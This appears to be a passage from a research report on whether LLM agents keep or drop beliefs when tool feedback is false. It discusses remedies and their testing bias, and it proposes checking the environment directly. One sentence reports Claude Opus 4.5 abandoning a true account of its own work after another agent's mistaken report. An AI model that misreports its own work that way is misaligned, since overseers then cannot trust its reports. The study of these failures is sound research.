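16.9q > 10.3(1 − q), or q > 0.38.

In the runs that supplied these cases, all 72 changes that the software reported as successful were in the database. A remedy that made agents doubt every success message would have lowered completion in those runs by about 10 points. But if a researcher tested the remedy only on false success messages, it would appear to raise completion by 17 points.

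The same bias affects most of the remedies above. The household simulator gave truthful observations, so EVU would have looked good even if it made agents believe everything they read. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that noisy feedback could make EVU's belief updates unstable. The number game's feedback was also designed to be accurate. EvoBelief has some protection, because it counts an inconclusive test neither for nor against a rule, but its developers say that environments with random effects would need statistical tests.

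Models give up justified answers when someone withdraws irrelevant evidence, and Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned a true account of its own work after another agent's mistaken report. Telling models to doubt themselves more could make this worse. Tests of each remedy therefore also need false alarms, such as an occasional report that a full cabinet is empty, and separate scores for giving up false beliefs and keeping true ones.

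Making the agent check the actual state of its environment can improve both scores. In the database experiment, agents completed 45% of tasks after receiving a true message that the change was missing and 49% after receiving a true message that it was present. An agent that looked up the row itself would have the same information regardless of the message, usually after one extra tool call.
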